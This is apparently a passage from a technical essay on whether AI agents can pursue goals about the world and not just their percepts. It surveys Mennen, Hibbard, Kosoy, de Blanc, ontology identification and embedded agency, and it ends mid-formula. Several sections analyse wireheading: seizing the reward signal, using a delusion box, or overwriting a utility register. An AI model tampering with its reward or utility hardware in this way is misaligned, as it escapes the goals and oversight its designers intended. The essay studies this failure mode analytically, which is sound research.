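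One commenter wondered whether chance would eventually make the agent stop waiting. Mennen answered with a variation in which waiting forever has a utility of 1 and taking a third action before cashing in has a utility of $-1{,}000$. An agent that fully trusts its future self should wait forever. But suppose that at each step it has a one-in-a-million chance of taking the third action by accident. By step 32, waiting one more step would add about 0.00095 to its utility, but the risk of an accident would subtract just over 0.001 in expectation, so it should stop waiting.

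### Hibbard's two-step method

Mennen's utility function has to assign a value to every possible program before the agent has learned anything. Hibbard proposed a less demanding design at about the same time, in which the agent learns a model of its environment and then calculates utility from the model. He drew partly on introspection. While writing, he believed his dogs were resting happily in the kitchen, although he could not see or hear them. He was judging their happiness by his mental model of the house, and watching a film that evening would not change this model because he knew films are make-believe.

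In the first step, the agent finds the single most probable model given its history. The model is a stochastic program, meaning one that can use random numbers, so it assigns a probability to the history instead of just matching it or failing to match it. For example, a model that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.128$. The agent multiplies this probability by the model's prior weight and picks the model with the highest product:

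$$\hat q = \arg\max_q\, P(h \mid q)\, 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

In the second step, it averages utility over the sequences of hidden states $z$ that the model could have gone through:

$$U(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, \hat q)\; u_{\hat q}(h, z)$$

The designer doesn't know what $\hat q$ will look like, so the goal has to begin as a specification, such as a description or a set of images, which the agent later matches to something in its model. Hibbard gives the example of a utility of 1 when "John Smith is healthy", which would require the agent to find John Smith and his health in whatever model it had learned. During a training period, the agent acts only to learn its environment, and then it switches to the utility function it will use from then on.

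Hibbard tested the idea on two small worlds. In one of them, three hidden bits change as follows, where xor is true when exactly one of its inputs is true:

$$s_t = r_{t-1} \text{ xor } v_{t-1}, \qquad r_t = s_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = r_{t-1}$$

At each step there is a 1% chance that $s$ takes the opposite value. The agent sees $s$ and $v$ on two displays but never sees $r$. It can also turn on a delusion box that makes the displays show whatever it chooses. Its goal is to guess $r$, and its utility is 1 when it guesses correctly and 0 otherwise.

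The agent can work out that the third bit exists. The two displayed bits usually repeat a seven-step pattern but have only four combinations, so another variable must track the position in the pattern. If the agent fakes the displays for a while and then stops, the pattern usually resumes where it should, so that variable doesn't depend on the displays. Hibbard wrote a program to check 1,458 candidates for the shortest set of rules, and only the true rules reproduced the pattern.

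Hibbard then proves that the trained agent will not use the delusion box. The bit $r$ always equals the value that $s$ had one step earlier, so an agent that watches the displays can guess it correctly every time. An agent that fakes them can't tell when a random change has occurred, so in the long run its guesses are right only half the time.

In the other example, the agent's goal is about something it can see. A visible bit keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random value, and the agent has to predict it one step ahead. With a working display, the agent can be certain of three predictions out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average utility of 0.875. With the delusion box permanently on, it averages 0.5.

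Hibbard's general explanation is that an agent of this type must keep observing to sharpen its estimates of the hidden state. I think this is right for his examples, where the whole task is to guess a bit, but there is a more general reason. Hibbard notes that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment no longer needs to observe anything. Such an agent might stop caring whether the box was on, but it still wouldn't gain anything by turning it on. If the goal is to make diamonds, for example, the main reason to leave the box alone is that changing a display doesn't produce any diamonds.

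Hibbard acknowledges other weaknesses in the design. His demonstration rests on two examples, not on a proof about a broad class of agents. The specification may also match nothing in the learned model, or several things at once, so he expects the method to work only where designers can make sound assumptions about the environment. In his 2013 note, he adds that an agent with an inaccurate model will have much simpler problems than wireheading, and gives the example that he might shoot himself if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

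### Worlds that the percepts cannot tell apart

An agent can correct some mistakes in its model by looking more closely, but it can never learn from observation which of two programs is true if both always produce the same percepts.

Suppose a workshop has a chute leading to a sealed vault, and nothing inside the vault can ever affect the agent's percepts. In program A, which is 100 bits long, diamonds that go down the chute stay in the vault. In program B, which is 103 bits long, they vanish on arrival. Whatever the agent does, both programs output the same percepts. Their weights are $2^{-100}$ and $2^{-103}$, so the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of A. Any percept that rules out one program also rules out the other, so the odds stay at 8 to 1 unless both are ruled out.

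The agent can either put 10 diamonds on display, where they are safe in both programs, or send 12 diamonds to the vault. If these are the only two programs left and the agent wants as many diamonds as possible, it compares these expected numbers:

| | Diamonds under A | Diamonds under B | Expected, odds 8 to 1 | Expected, odds 1 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Vault | 12 | 0 | 10.67 | 1.33 |

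At odds of 8 to 1, the agent uses the vault. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. In another language, A might be 103 bits long and B 100, and the agent would put the diamonds on display.

The choice of language usually matters much less. Switching from one universal language to another can lengthen a program by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the two. If two programs predict different percepts, enough evidence will outweigh the resulting difference in prior weight. A and B predict the same percepts, so no evidence can do this, and an arbitrary feature of the prior permanently determines what the agent does with its diamonds.

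Hibbard's agent, by contrast, keeps only its most probable model, so it would treat A as certain. If the vault could take only 11 diamonds, Mennen's agent would expect $11 \times 8/9 \approx 9.8$ of them to survive and would choose the display, while Hibbard's would expect all 11 to survive and would choose the vault.

The example also shows why it matters that Mennen's formula refers to programs. AIXI's prior can be written as a mixture of predictions, with one entry for each way that percepts might depend on actions. A and B then become a single entry with the combined weight $2^{-100} + 2^{-103}$. This makes no difference to AIXI, since its rewards are part of the percepts, but evaluating a goal about the vault requires knowing how the weight divides between the two programs. A designer could still write the probability 8/9 into a utility function over histories, but could not get that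 number from the mixture.

The agent's goal here is clearly about the external world. If B is the true program, sending the diamonds to the vault is a failure, even though no percept will ever reveal it. But the goal is strange, because its success depends partly on something the agent can only guess at and never investigate.

### Rewards that the agent does not perceive

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, looks for goals that go beyond the agent's percepts but don't depend on facts like these. She starts with an ordinary case in which Alice, who lives in Dominica, donates to a malaria charity to save somebody in Africa. Alice may never see the result, but someone could go and check.

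In Kosoy's initial model, the world has hidden states with rewards between 0 and 1, and the agent receives observations but no reward signal. Replacing these rewards with their expected values given the agent's history would not change any policy's expected utility, but it would hide how much the agent loses through ignorance. Researchers measure that loss as regret, the gap between the agent's expected utility and that of an agent that knew the true environment from the start.

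Kosoy's simplest example has a starting state worth 1/2, a good state worth 1 and a bad state worth 0. One action always leads to the good state and another always leads to the bad state, but the agent doesn't know which is which, and every state produces the same observation. If both possibilities are equally likely, every policy has an expected reward of 1/2 per step. If the agent discounts each step by a factor of 0.9, its expected total is 5, while an informed agent would get 9.5. Experience can't close this gap. She compares such a goal to Alice caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world looks the same whatever happens to the monster.

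To exclude these cases, Kosoy defines an "instrumental state" by its observable consequences: the probability of every future series of observations under every policy the agent might follow. Two situations that give the same probabilities under every policy count as the same state. An instrumental reward function is a continuous, affine function on these states, where affine means that the reward of a 50–50 mixture of two states is the average of their rewards.

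Kosoy's first theorem shows that for any instrumental reward function, there is an experiment that is certain to end and gives the agent an unbiased estimate of the reward at the moment the experiment began. Conversely, every such experiment with a bounded score defines an instrumental reward function. The agent may rarely want to run the experiment, however. She imagines a paperclip maximizer operating levers on a closed box that contains manipulators and scrap metal. It can open a shutter to see the metal, but this makes the manipulators move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. Its best policy is to look occasionally while it learns what the levers do, and then keep the shutter closed.

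The second theorem is about learning when the agent can see every state but doesn't know what the states mean, like a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. If no mistake is irreversible and the experiments take a limited time on average, there are policies whose average regret per step goes to zero as the agent cares more about the distant future. The bound on this regret shrinks roughly as the cube root of $1 - \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

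More recent work studies practical versions of this problem. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) formalizes tasks where the agent can't always observe its reward and may, for example, have to ask a human to supervise it. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows that a standard way of exploring, which treats uncertain options as good until experience proves otherwise, can fail in such tasks because trying an option may not reveal its reward. In one of the paper's examples, an agent collects coins but can see what they are worth only if it first pushes a button, which brings it negative rewards. The coins count whether or not the agent sees their value, so the best policy is to ignore the button and take the large coin, but an agent that has never pushed the button can't know this.

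An instrumental reward depends on what the agent *would* observe if it ran the right tests, so taping a photograph over a lens won't increase the reward if one of the tests is to remove the photograph. But a fake that no test could expose would count as the real thing. Mennen's utility function can count such a fake as a failure, but it then has to rely on the prior for whatever the tests can't determine. Kosoy's goals are therefore closer to the percepts than Mennen's, although neither depends only on what the agent actually observes.

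Kosoy notes that her definition also has trouble with goals that outlast the agent. For example, a robot bodyguard might be able to save its client only by blocking a bullet with its body. If the robot receives the same blank observation forever after it is destroyed, every way of being destroyed is the same instrumental state with the same reward, whether or not the client survives. Allowing unobservable rewards would easily fix this but would remove the guarantee that the agent can learn.

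### When expected utility does not converge

A program can contain far more than a dozen diamonds. In a program 50 bits longer than A, sending a single diamond to the vault could create $10^{100}$ more. This program has about $10^{-15}$ of A's weight, but it adds about $10^{85}$ diamonds to the expected value of using the chute. A slightly longer program could contain a far larger number, and the agent can never check what is in the vault.

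de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, proves that this kind of problem can make expected utility meaningless. His theorem is about agents that assign utility to infinite sequences of percepts. It assumes that the agent gives every computable environment a probability above some computable lower bound, as a Solomonoff-style prior does. It also assumes that the utility function is computably unbounded, which means roughly that a program can find sequences of percepts with guaranteed utilities as high as one likes. The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If the function is computably unbounded below as well as above, it is always undefined.

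The proof uses a function $B(n)$, defined as the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs in a numbered list of all programs outputs before halting. $B(n)$ exceeds every computable function for infinitely many $n$. Some environments run one of these programs and then give the agent percepts worth at least as much as that program's output. The probabilities of these environments stay above a computable bound, while the utilities grow like $B(n)$. Utility times probability is therefore at least 1 for infinitely many environments, and a sum with infinitely many such terms can't have a finite total.

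De Blanc considers the domain of the utility function perhaps his most questionable assumption, because it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of family and friends rather than the people themselves. The theorem doesn't cover functions with other domains, though he thought it might extend to some of them. The same proof should work for Mennen's agent if, for any number, one can write a program that fits the history and contains at least that many diamonds.

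Dewey's agent avoids this problem if it has a fixed lifetime and a finite set of actions and percepts, because there are then only finitely many histories and one of them has the highest utility. Even a short lifetime doesn't prevent the problem for Mennen's agent, since a program can contain any number of diamonds after a single step.

De Blanc lists other solutions, such as considering fewer environments or using an uncomputable utility function, but suggests that the simplest may be to bound the utility function, as Mennen does. Suppose $n$ diamonds are worth $n/(n + 1000)$, so that 1,000 diamonds are worth 0.5 and no number is worth more than 1. The program with $10^{100}$ diamonds can then change the comparison between two policies by at most its tiny weight. More generally, if the agent ignores programs with a combined weight of $w$, the error in comparing any two policies is at most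 $w$ times the range of $u$. Every policy has a finite expected utility, and the agent can approximate it as closely as it likes by considering enough programs.

However, boundedness also restricts which goals the agent can have. The agent can still prefer more diamonds to fewer, but it can't value every additional diamond equally. With the function above, a second thousand diamonds adds about 0.17 to its utility, while another thousand on top of a million adds about a millionth. Boundedness also doesn't determine the relative probabilities of A and B.

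### Whether there is a formula for any goal

These results let us assess Yudkowsky's claim that, given unlimited computing power, we can write a formula for an agent that optimizes "any given goal". *Orthogonality Thesis* makes this claim only for agents larger than their environments. The formula can't be AIXI-tl's, since he concedes that AIXI-tl can care only about its sensory data.

The claim is easiest to defend for an agent that knows exactly how its world works. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules, and a glider is a five-cell pattern that travels across it. Suppose an agent outside a 100-by-100 grid can switch on one cell at each of 20 steps and wants as many gliders as possible at the end. There are $10^{80}$ possible plans. With enough computing power, the agent can simulate each plan, count the gliders and choose the plan that produces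 the most. A picture of a glider on a screen would not add to the count, so the goal is about the grid itself. The agent has to be larger than its environment because it must simulate the whole grid many times.

This agent has little general intelligence, since it can deal with only one world. Mennen's formula extends the idea to an agent with a universal prior. Let $q^*$ be a particular program that runs the grid, and define $u$ as a bounded function of the number of gliders in $q^*$, and as 0 in every other program. The agent still learns from its percepts as AIXI does. The other programs score 0 whatever the agent does, so they can't affect its choice. As long as its percepts are consistent with $q^*$, it will try to make gliders, even if $q^*$ has a very small share of the total weight. If its percepts ever rule out $q^*$, it will be indifferent among all its actions.

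We can replace $q^*$ with any other computable world and gliders with anything we can define in that world. Mennen's formula therefore supports Yudkowsky's claim, under certain assumptions. The environment has to be computable. Otherwise, the agent's hypotheses will not include the true state of the world, and $u$ will score only approximations to it, which the agent has selected for predicting percepts, not for counting gliders. The utility function has to be bounded and, for an agent with no fixed lifetime, continuous. The agent also has to be separate from its environment, and "any given goal" has to mean any goal for which somebody has already supplied $u$.

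The claim is also only about agents with unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky argues that there is no known reason to expect practical versions of some of these agents but not others, such as maximizers of worthwhile happiness but not of paperclips. That may be true, but both of those goals are about the world. Practical agents might be limited to goals about their percepts, in which case neither maximizer would exist. According to Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives some significant probability to something like this, though it is not his main hypothesis. The reason would be that only direct functions of sense data can be supervised well enough when a powerful system retrains itself. In the comments, Christiano also asks whether the thesis should count an agent that just runs a very dumb search on an enormous computer, as the glider-maker does. He thinks it makes more sense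 to also require efficiency, and he finds 99% confidence in that version far too high.

The assumption about $u$ needs the most work in an existence proof about unlimited agents. We could write the glider-maker's utility function because we knew the program $q^*$ and could find the gliders in it. Nobody has a program for our universe, and an agent that had to learn one might learn a program in which no variable obviously stands for a diamond or a paperclip.

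## Carrying a goal from one description of the world to another

A universal agent considers every program as a hypothesis, so the only part of a hypothesis we can interpret in advance is its output. If the agent has a webcam, we know that the output bits stand for the webcam's picture. The program may also contain a model of a room with a diamond in it, but we don't know the model's format or which part of it represents the diamond.

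The Arbital article *Ontology identification problem* gives an extreme example. A program might predict the webcam's bits by simulating a huge universe, finding an advanced civilization there, and giving that civilization a reason to guess the next bit. To count the diamonds in the room, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilization, and search its thoughts for a concept like our concept of a diamond.

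A model's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. Ontology identification means finding what a goal stated in one ontology corresponds to in another. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, points out that we need ontology identification even to evaluate an agent. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence adds up rewards, which are part of the agent's percepts. But to measure how much diamond an agent made, we would have to start from a Turing machine and a history of actions and observations, and locate the atoms.

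### The diamond-maximizer problem

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks for a program that would make about as much diamond as physically possible if run on a large enough computer. He chose diamond because it has a crisp definition. A carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, and the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way, with each atom's time measured along its own path.

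With unlimited computing power, the program can predict and plan by running every hypothesis and comparing every plan, as AIXI does. Because the goal is crisply defined, nobody has to describe something as complicated as human happiness. If the problem is still hard, neither slow computers nor complex values can fully explain why.

If the computer is a physical object, much remains unsolved, because the program has to reason about its own hardware, the successors it might build and other agents that can predict it. Yudkowsky therefore also describes an "unreflective" version, in which the computer sits outside the world and no other agent creates such problems. He thinks ontology identification is plausibly the main difficulty left in this version. In a comment, Christiano doubted that making diamonds would be much easier than achieving the goals people really care about.

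According to Arbital, the programmer may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, since physicists may yet find something beneath quarks, or how the agent's model represents diamonds. A LessWrong page, *ontology identification*, compares these problems to tying a goal to an unknown territory and to an unknown map, respectively. The unknown representation would probably cause trouble first, because an agent is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

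### Carbon atoms in a quantum world

Arbital illustrates the first difficulty with an imaginary agent called AIXI-atomic, whose programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Every hypothesis it considers is a universe of classical atoms, described in a single format that lists each atom's element number and the atoms it is bonded to. The programmers supply a rule for turning simulated light at the webcam into data. They can locate the diamonds exactly in every hypothesis, so the utility function counts carbon atoms (element 6) bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms.

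Suppose we run AIXI-atomic in our own universe. Its experiments give quantum results that no simple world of classical atoms would produce. The simplest hypothesis that still fits is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. Under this hypothesis, a diamond in the laboratory is only data inside the computer, so it is worth nothing to the agent. The agent will try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the computer, and it isn't obvious what it would do.

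Adding quantum hypotheses would not help unless the utility function applied to them. Suppose they have all but a millionth of the weight, but score 0 whatever the agent does because they contain no records with the number 6. The agent would then choose between plans based only on the hypotheses that make up the remaining millionth. According to Arbital, it would behave as if it considered quantum worlds impossible.

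A person who wanted diamonds and then learned nuclear physics would identify carbon atoms as nuclei with six protons, plus their electrons. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and says there is no candidate formula for it. The step can also involve a choice. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and a goal written before anyone knew about neutrons doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts. Yudkowsky's definition includes it. Quantum theory makes the step harder because atoms are no longer basic or sharply defined objects.

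### De Blanc's translation between finite models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a procedure for carrying a goal between very small models. The agent's utility function refers to the states of an old model, $O_0$, but the agent now believes a new model, $O_1$. Each model has finitely many hidden states. An action moves the model from one state to another with certain probabilities, and each state produces observations with certain probabilities.

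The procedure looks for a map $\phi$ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it corresponds to:

$$U_1(s) = \sum_z \phi(z \mid s)\, U_0(z)$$

In de Blanc's example, an agent believed it was in a corridor of four squares and wanted to stand at the right end, but it has now learned that the corridor has five. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither.

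To find $\phi$, de Blanc introduces a second map, from old states to new ones, and scores the two maps by how well they let each model reproduce the other's predictions. Suppose the agent is on new square 5 and moves left. The new model puts it on square 4. To make the same prediction with the old model, we translate new square 5 into old square 4, move left to old square 3, and translate back. With de Blanc's best maps, this gives new square 4 with probability 0.715 and new square 3 with probability 0.283. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution approximates another, and here it is $-\log_2 0.715$, or about 0.48 bits. The total score adds the penalties for every state and action in both directions, along with similar penalties for wrong predictions about what the agent sees. A map that reversed the corridor would score badly because it would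 predict the left end where the agent sees the right.

De Blanc's program started with random maps and kept making small changes that improved the score. It found several solutions that no small change could improve. The best of ten runs gave this $\phi$:

| New square | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
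| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utility was 1 on square 4 and 0 elsewhere, so the new utility is 1 on square 5 and 0 elsewhere. The agent should still go to the right end.

Other goals have less obvious translations. If the agent had wanted to stand on old square 3, the same map would give new square 4 a utility of 1 and new square 3 a utility of 0.496. Old square 3 was one step from the right end and two steps from the left, but no square in the longer corridor is both. The right translation depends on why the agent wanted to be there, and the utility function doesn't contain that information.

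One merit of the procedure is that its score doesn't depend on utility, so it isn't biased towards translations that make the goal easy. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, worries that agents that learn their own abstractions might have this sort of bias, and settle on a description of the world that only makes their goals look achieved.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It assumes that both models have the same actions, observations and time steps, and it would take far too long on large models. It also relies entirely on the models' structure, which can fail to single out the correct translation. Suppose a cup hides a coin, nothing the agent sees depends on which side is up, and one of the agent's actions turns the coin over. The agent wants heads and is 80% sure that the coin already shows heads. A translation that swaps heads and tails gets the same score as the correct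 one because it predicts every movement and observation just as well. But it would lead the agent to turn the coin over, when the correct translation would lead it to leave the coin alone.

### Learning the goal again from examples

Another approach is to keep the examples that taught the agent its goal and reuse them whenever its model changes. In the comments on Arbital's page, Christiano similarly suggested that whatever process first taught an agent what a word refers to could teach it again under a new physical theory. The diamond problem seemed strange to him because it tempts people to write the goal directly into a particular model, which he considered a dead end. He agreed, though, that getting agents to care about the real world is a genuine problem.

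Abram Demski examines this approach in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). For example, we might want a system to build bridges. It learns a predictive model of the world, and separately learns a classifier that identifies which states of the model contain a properly built bridge. The classifier's input is the model's state rather than the camera image, so it should reject a plan to play a video of a bridge in front of the camera. When the physics in the model changes, the system trains a new classifier on the old examples.

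The problem is that people labelled those examples. If three of 1,000 labels are wrong, the rule "there is a bridge" agrees with 997 labels, while the rule "people labelled this situation as a bridge for this system" agrees with all 1,000. Even perfect labelling would only make the two rules tie. Adding counterexamples doesn't help either, because the second rule also fits any example that people label as not a bridge. Demski suggests asking people about imaginary worlds that contain bridges but nobody to label them. The system would then have to explain its model in terms people understand, which may be just as hard.

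This failure is a bigger problem for engineers than for the orthogonality thesis. Whether people applied a label is a fact about the world, so a system that learned the second rule would have a goal about the world, though not the one its designers wanted.

Relearning also requires a model in which the classifier can find something suitable. *implications of automated ontology identification* notes that a predictor could be a giant lookup table unless its internal structure is constrained. Arbital proposes allowing only hypotheses written in a language that makes causes visible, such as a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. A designer could then refer to "the cause of the diamond pictures". But the simplest network that fits the data might merely simulate some other program, which would hide the diamonds again.

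### Goals whose objects may not exist

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) raises the possibility that nothing in the new model corresponds to the goal. People mostly care about latent variables, such as trees or other people's happiness, which they infer rather than observe directly. You might want somebody who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even though you will never find out. Merely believing it wouldn't satisfy you. Yet "happiness" and "person" are variables in your model of the world, and your model may be wrong. Somebody who wants ghosts to be happy also wants more than to believe they are, but if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy this wish.

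An AI that tries to help such a person will make the person's mistakes if it uses the person's model, but a better model may not contain the variables the person cares about. Wentworth argues that we lack a good account of what it means for a variable in one model to correspond to something in another model or in the world.

Part of the answer may be that some patterns recur in many places. Trees follow such a pattern, and you can learn about other trees by examining one, so even an alien with very different concepts could recognize the pattern. The same is probably true of diamonds, because every diamond has the same arrangement of bonds, which makes them all hard.

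Some translations are much easier than others. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) distinguishes several kinds of case. In some, the level of detail changes, as when subatomic particles replace atoms. In others, the context changes, as when a gesture that is harmless in one culture is an insult in another. A goal can also turn out to have no object, like the goal of finding your sister when you don't have one. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong says that a car painted a new colour is obviously still a car, but that after an extreme change of ontology it may not be clear what to do.

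The orthogonality thesis can allow goals about ghosts as an exception, since it covers only "more or less" any final goal. Its defenders have a stronger case with paperclips and diamonds, because we already know roughly what those consist of.

### What makes an inner state about diamonds

If a variable in the agent's model rises whenever there are more diamonds, it may also rise whenever the camera shows something that glitters, so one can ask why it represents diamonds and not glitter. In a standard philosophical version of this question, which Petersen applies to AI, a frog flicks out its tongue at a small dark object and swallows a metal ball. The frog may have mistaken the ball for a fly, or it may have correctly detected a small dark moving thing, or just a spot on its retina.

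A simple causal theory holds that a frog's mental state represents whatever causes it. But a fly and the spot it makes on the retina both cause the state, and the theory gives no way to choose between them. It also has trouble explaining mistakes, since a metal ball can cause the state too, and the state would then correctly represent the ball. Teleological theories, such as Ruth Garrett Millikan's, appeal to the state's function. If the state evolved to help frogs catch flies, a frog that swallows a metal ball has made a mistake. But evolution favoured snapping at small dark things because they were usually flies, so it is hard to say whether the state's function is to detect flies or small dark things.

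A teleological theory might base a machine's goal on what its designers built it to do. The function of AIXI with a paperclip inspector would then be to make paperclips, and seizing the reward signal would be a malfunction. This gives Armstrong's original argument some support, because the machine's goal would in one sense be paperclips. But AIXI would still seize the signal at the first good opportunity, and it would be planning exactly as its equation specifies. The orthogonality thesis is about what an intelligent agent might actually pursue, so a goal that exists only in its designers' intentions isn't enough.

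Fred Dretske offers a more useful idea about what a creature's inner state means. If the creature has a fixed number of ways to detect flies, one can always say that the state means "the first sign, or the second, or the third", but if it can keep learning new ways, there is no fixed list of signs for the state to mean. Daniel Dennett doubts that such a state always has a definite meaning, but thinks that richer senses and more flexible behaviour leave fewer plausible interpretations. Petersen applies this to rewards. A machine rewarded only for the sight of paperclips may just want images, but it more plausibly wants paperclips if its reward also depends on the feel of wire going in and the sound of finished clips landing on the pile.

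However, a delusion box can rewrite the whole percept, so an agent that scores its inputs could fake the wire and the tinkling along with the picture. Dretske's point applies better to an agent that scores the diamonds in its model. Almost anything might change such an agent's estimate, including a stone's weight, a jeweller's receipt or the fact that it taped a photograph over its lens. If the variable in its model represented images of diamonds, the agent would have no reason to reject a perfect image that it knew was fake.

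### Whether a stipulated goal is enough

Much of this work assumes that we want to give an agent a goal we can name, such as making diamonds. A defender of the orthogonality thesis may not need to do that. Mennen's formula for an agent with a fixed lifetime accepts any bounded function of environment programs and actions, so one could define the goal with an infinite table that lists how much diamond each program contains after each sequence of actions. Nobody could write out this table, and perhaps no finite rule could generate it. But a mathematical function can exist even if nobody can calculate it, and AIXI is already incomputable.

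A much smaller stipulation may be enough. Suppose some program $q^*$ computes our universe exactly, apart from the agent's actions. If we give the agent the glider-maker's utility function with diamonds in place of gliders, it will try to make real diamonds from its first step. We can specify $q^*$ without knowing what it is, just as we can specify a number as "the smallest prime above $10^{1000}$" without knowing its digits. On this view, ontology identification is a problem for an engineer who has to write the utility function without knowing $q^*$, but it doesn't affect whether the agent is possible.

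Critics can reply that neither stipulation gives the agent the goal of making diamonds. The infinite table must assign a number to every program, including lookup tables that contain only percepts. There may be no correct number for these programs, and filling in arbitrary ones produces something that looks more like a list of unrelated goals than a single goal. The existence of a suitable utility function isn't enough, because even a brick maximizes some utility function.

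The smaller stipulation avoids the strange programs but builds a complete theory of physics into the goal. The agent acts as though it were certain of $q^*$ because it doesn't care what happens if $q^*$ is false, so its ability to learn about other worlds doesn't contribute to its success. If physics turned out slightly different, the agent would lose interest in diamonds, whereas someone who wanted diamonds would still want them. In this respect the agent is like AIXI-atomic, except that its designers happened to guess the right physics.

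These objections are good reasons to doubt that the agent's goal is "diamonds" in the ordinary sense, but they don't show that the goal is about percepts. Two plans can give the agent identical percepts, apart from its own actions, and still produce different amounts of diamond in $q^*$. The agent will choose the plan that produces more. So if the assumptions about $q^*$ hold, stipulation is enough to refute the claim that a universal planner can pursue only its own inputs.

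It gives weaker support to the claim that an intelligent agent could have more or less any goal we can name. For that claim to hold, the agent should recognize diamonds in any physics it might reasonably come to believe. Since its utility is bounded, it doesn't need a correct answer for every lookup table, as long as the lookup tables have very little combined weight. It still needs a rule that finds the diamonds in the programs with most of the weight, and both Soares and Arbital describe finding such a rule as an open problem.

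## Agents whose own code and senses are part of the world

The stipulated program $q^*$ computes our whole universe apart from the agent's actions. But a real machine's actions would also be part of the universe, because a computer made of atoms would produce them. AIXI isn't built to reason about this. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is running their mind. AIXI likewise assumes that its own formula will choose all its future actions, whatever happens in the environment.

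The agent's body can be on the environment's side of this boundary. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau points out that an agent like AIXI can therefore predict that a falling anvil will destroy its sensors and arms. But AIXI can't represent the possibility that damage to the computer running it will make it go on acting by a different rule. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents like AIXI "dualistic" and contrasts them with embedded agents, which are smaller than their environment and made of similar parts.

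An agent that wants as much diamond as possible can't ignore its own hardware. Its computer probably contains some carbon, which could become diamond. More importantly, the computer stores the agent's goal, memory and planning program, and changing any of these could affect how much diamond the agent makes. An example of an agent outside its world, like the glider-maker, may be enough to show that a world-directed goal is logically possible. But to show that an agent with such a goal could exist in our universe, we need to know what it would do about its own code.

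### Whether the agent wants a high number

In April 2011, Curt Welch objected to Dewey's proposal in a newsgroup thread named after Dewey's paper, *Learning What to Value*. Dewey had argued that reward maximizers would seize their reward and had proposed giving the agent a utility function instead. Welch replied that such an agent needs hardware to calculate the utility, so the machine has two parts, one that calculates a value and another that picks actions to make this value high. He argued that the second part is a reward maximizer and that an intelligent one will realize it can tamper with the first. In his view, it makes no difference whether we call the calculating hardware part of the agent or part of the environment.

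Dewey answered that the two kinds of agent use their evaluations differently. A reward maximizer tries to predict what its rewarder will do tomorrow because its goal is to get tomorrow's reward. A utility maximizer judges possible futures by its current utility function, not by the utility it will assign once they arrive.

Suppose the diamond robot stores its utility in a memory register. It can try to make a diamond, with a 0.8 chance of success, or it can permanently set the register to 1 and stop working, which leaves a 0.05 chance of a diamond. If it scores each plan by the register's future value, working scores 0.8 and tampering scores 1. If it scores each plan by its current utility function, which depends on whether a diamond is made, working still scores 0.8 but tampering scores 0.05. Both calculations require hardware, but only the first gives the robot a reason to tamper.

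Welch was right that the agent could change the hardware and would probably find out how, but this doesn't show that it would want to. Tim Tyler, who had started the thread, thought that agents like Dewey's would probably wirehead unless their designers took special care, but that the calculator's location made some difference. Designers can build a goal into an agent that contains its own calculator, whereas an agent with an external one has to work out the goal from its rewards. Welch conceded that in some designs the value might be so entangled with the rest of the machinery that the agent would break itself before it could benefit from a false reading.

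In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) discuss a machine with a "utilometer", a memory unit that measures progress towards some goal X. They say that if the machine manipulates the utilometer directly, we were mistaken about its goal, which was always to maximize the stored number. On this view, Welch described a machine with a different goal and did not show that a machine couldn't have X as its goal.

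### Three kinds of self-modifying agent

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this question. In its model, each action has two parts, an ordinary action in the world and a choice of the agent's utility function for the next step. In another version, the agent chooses its next policy instead. The agent can make any modification at any time, which deliberately exaggerates what a real machine could do.

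An agent can evaluate its options in three ways. Let $u_t$ be its utility function at step $t$, $h_{1:k}$ the history up to step $k$ without the record of modifications, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The agent then maximizes one of these quantities:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_{1:k})\Big] \\
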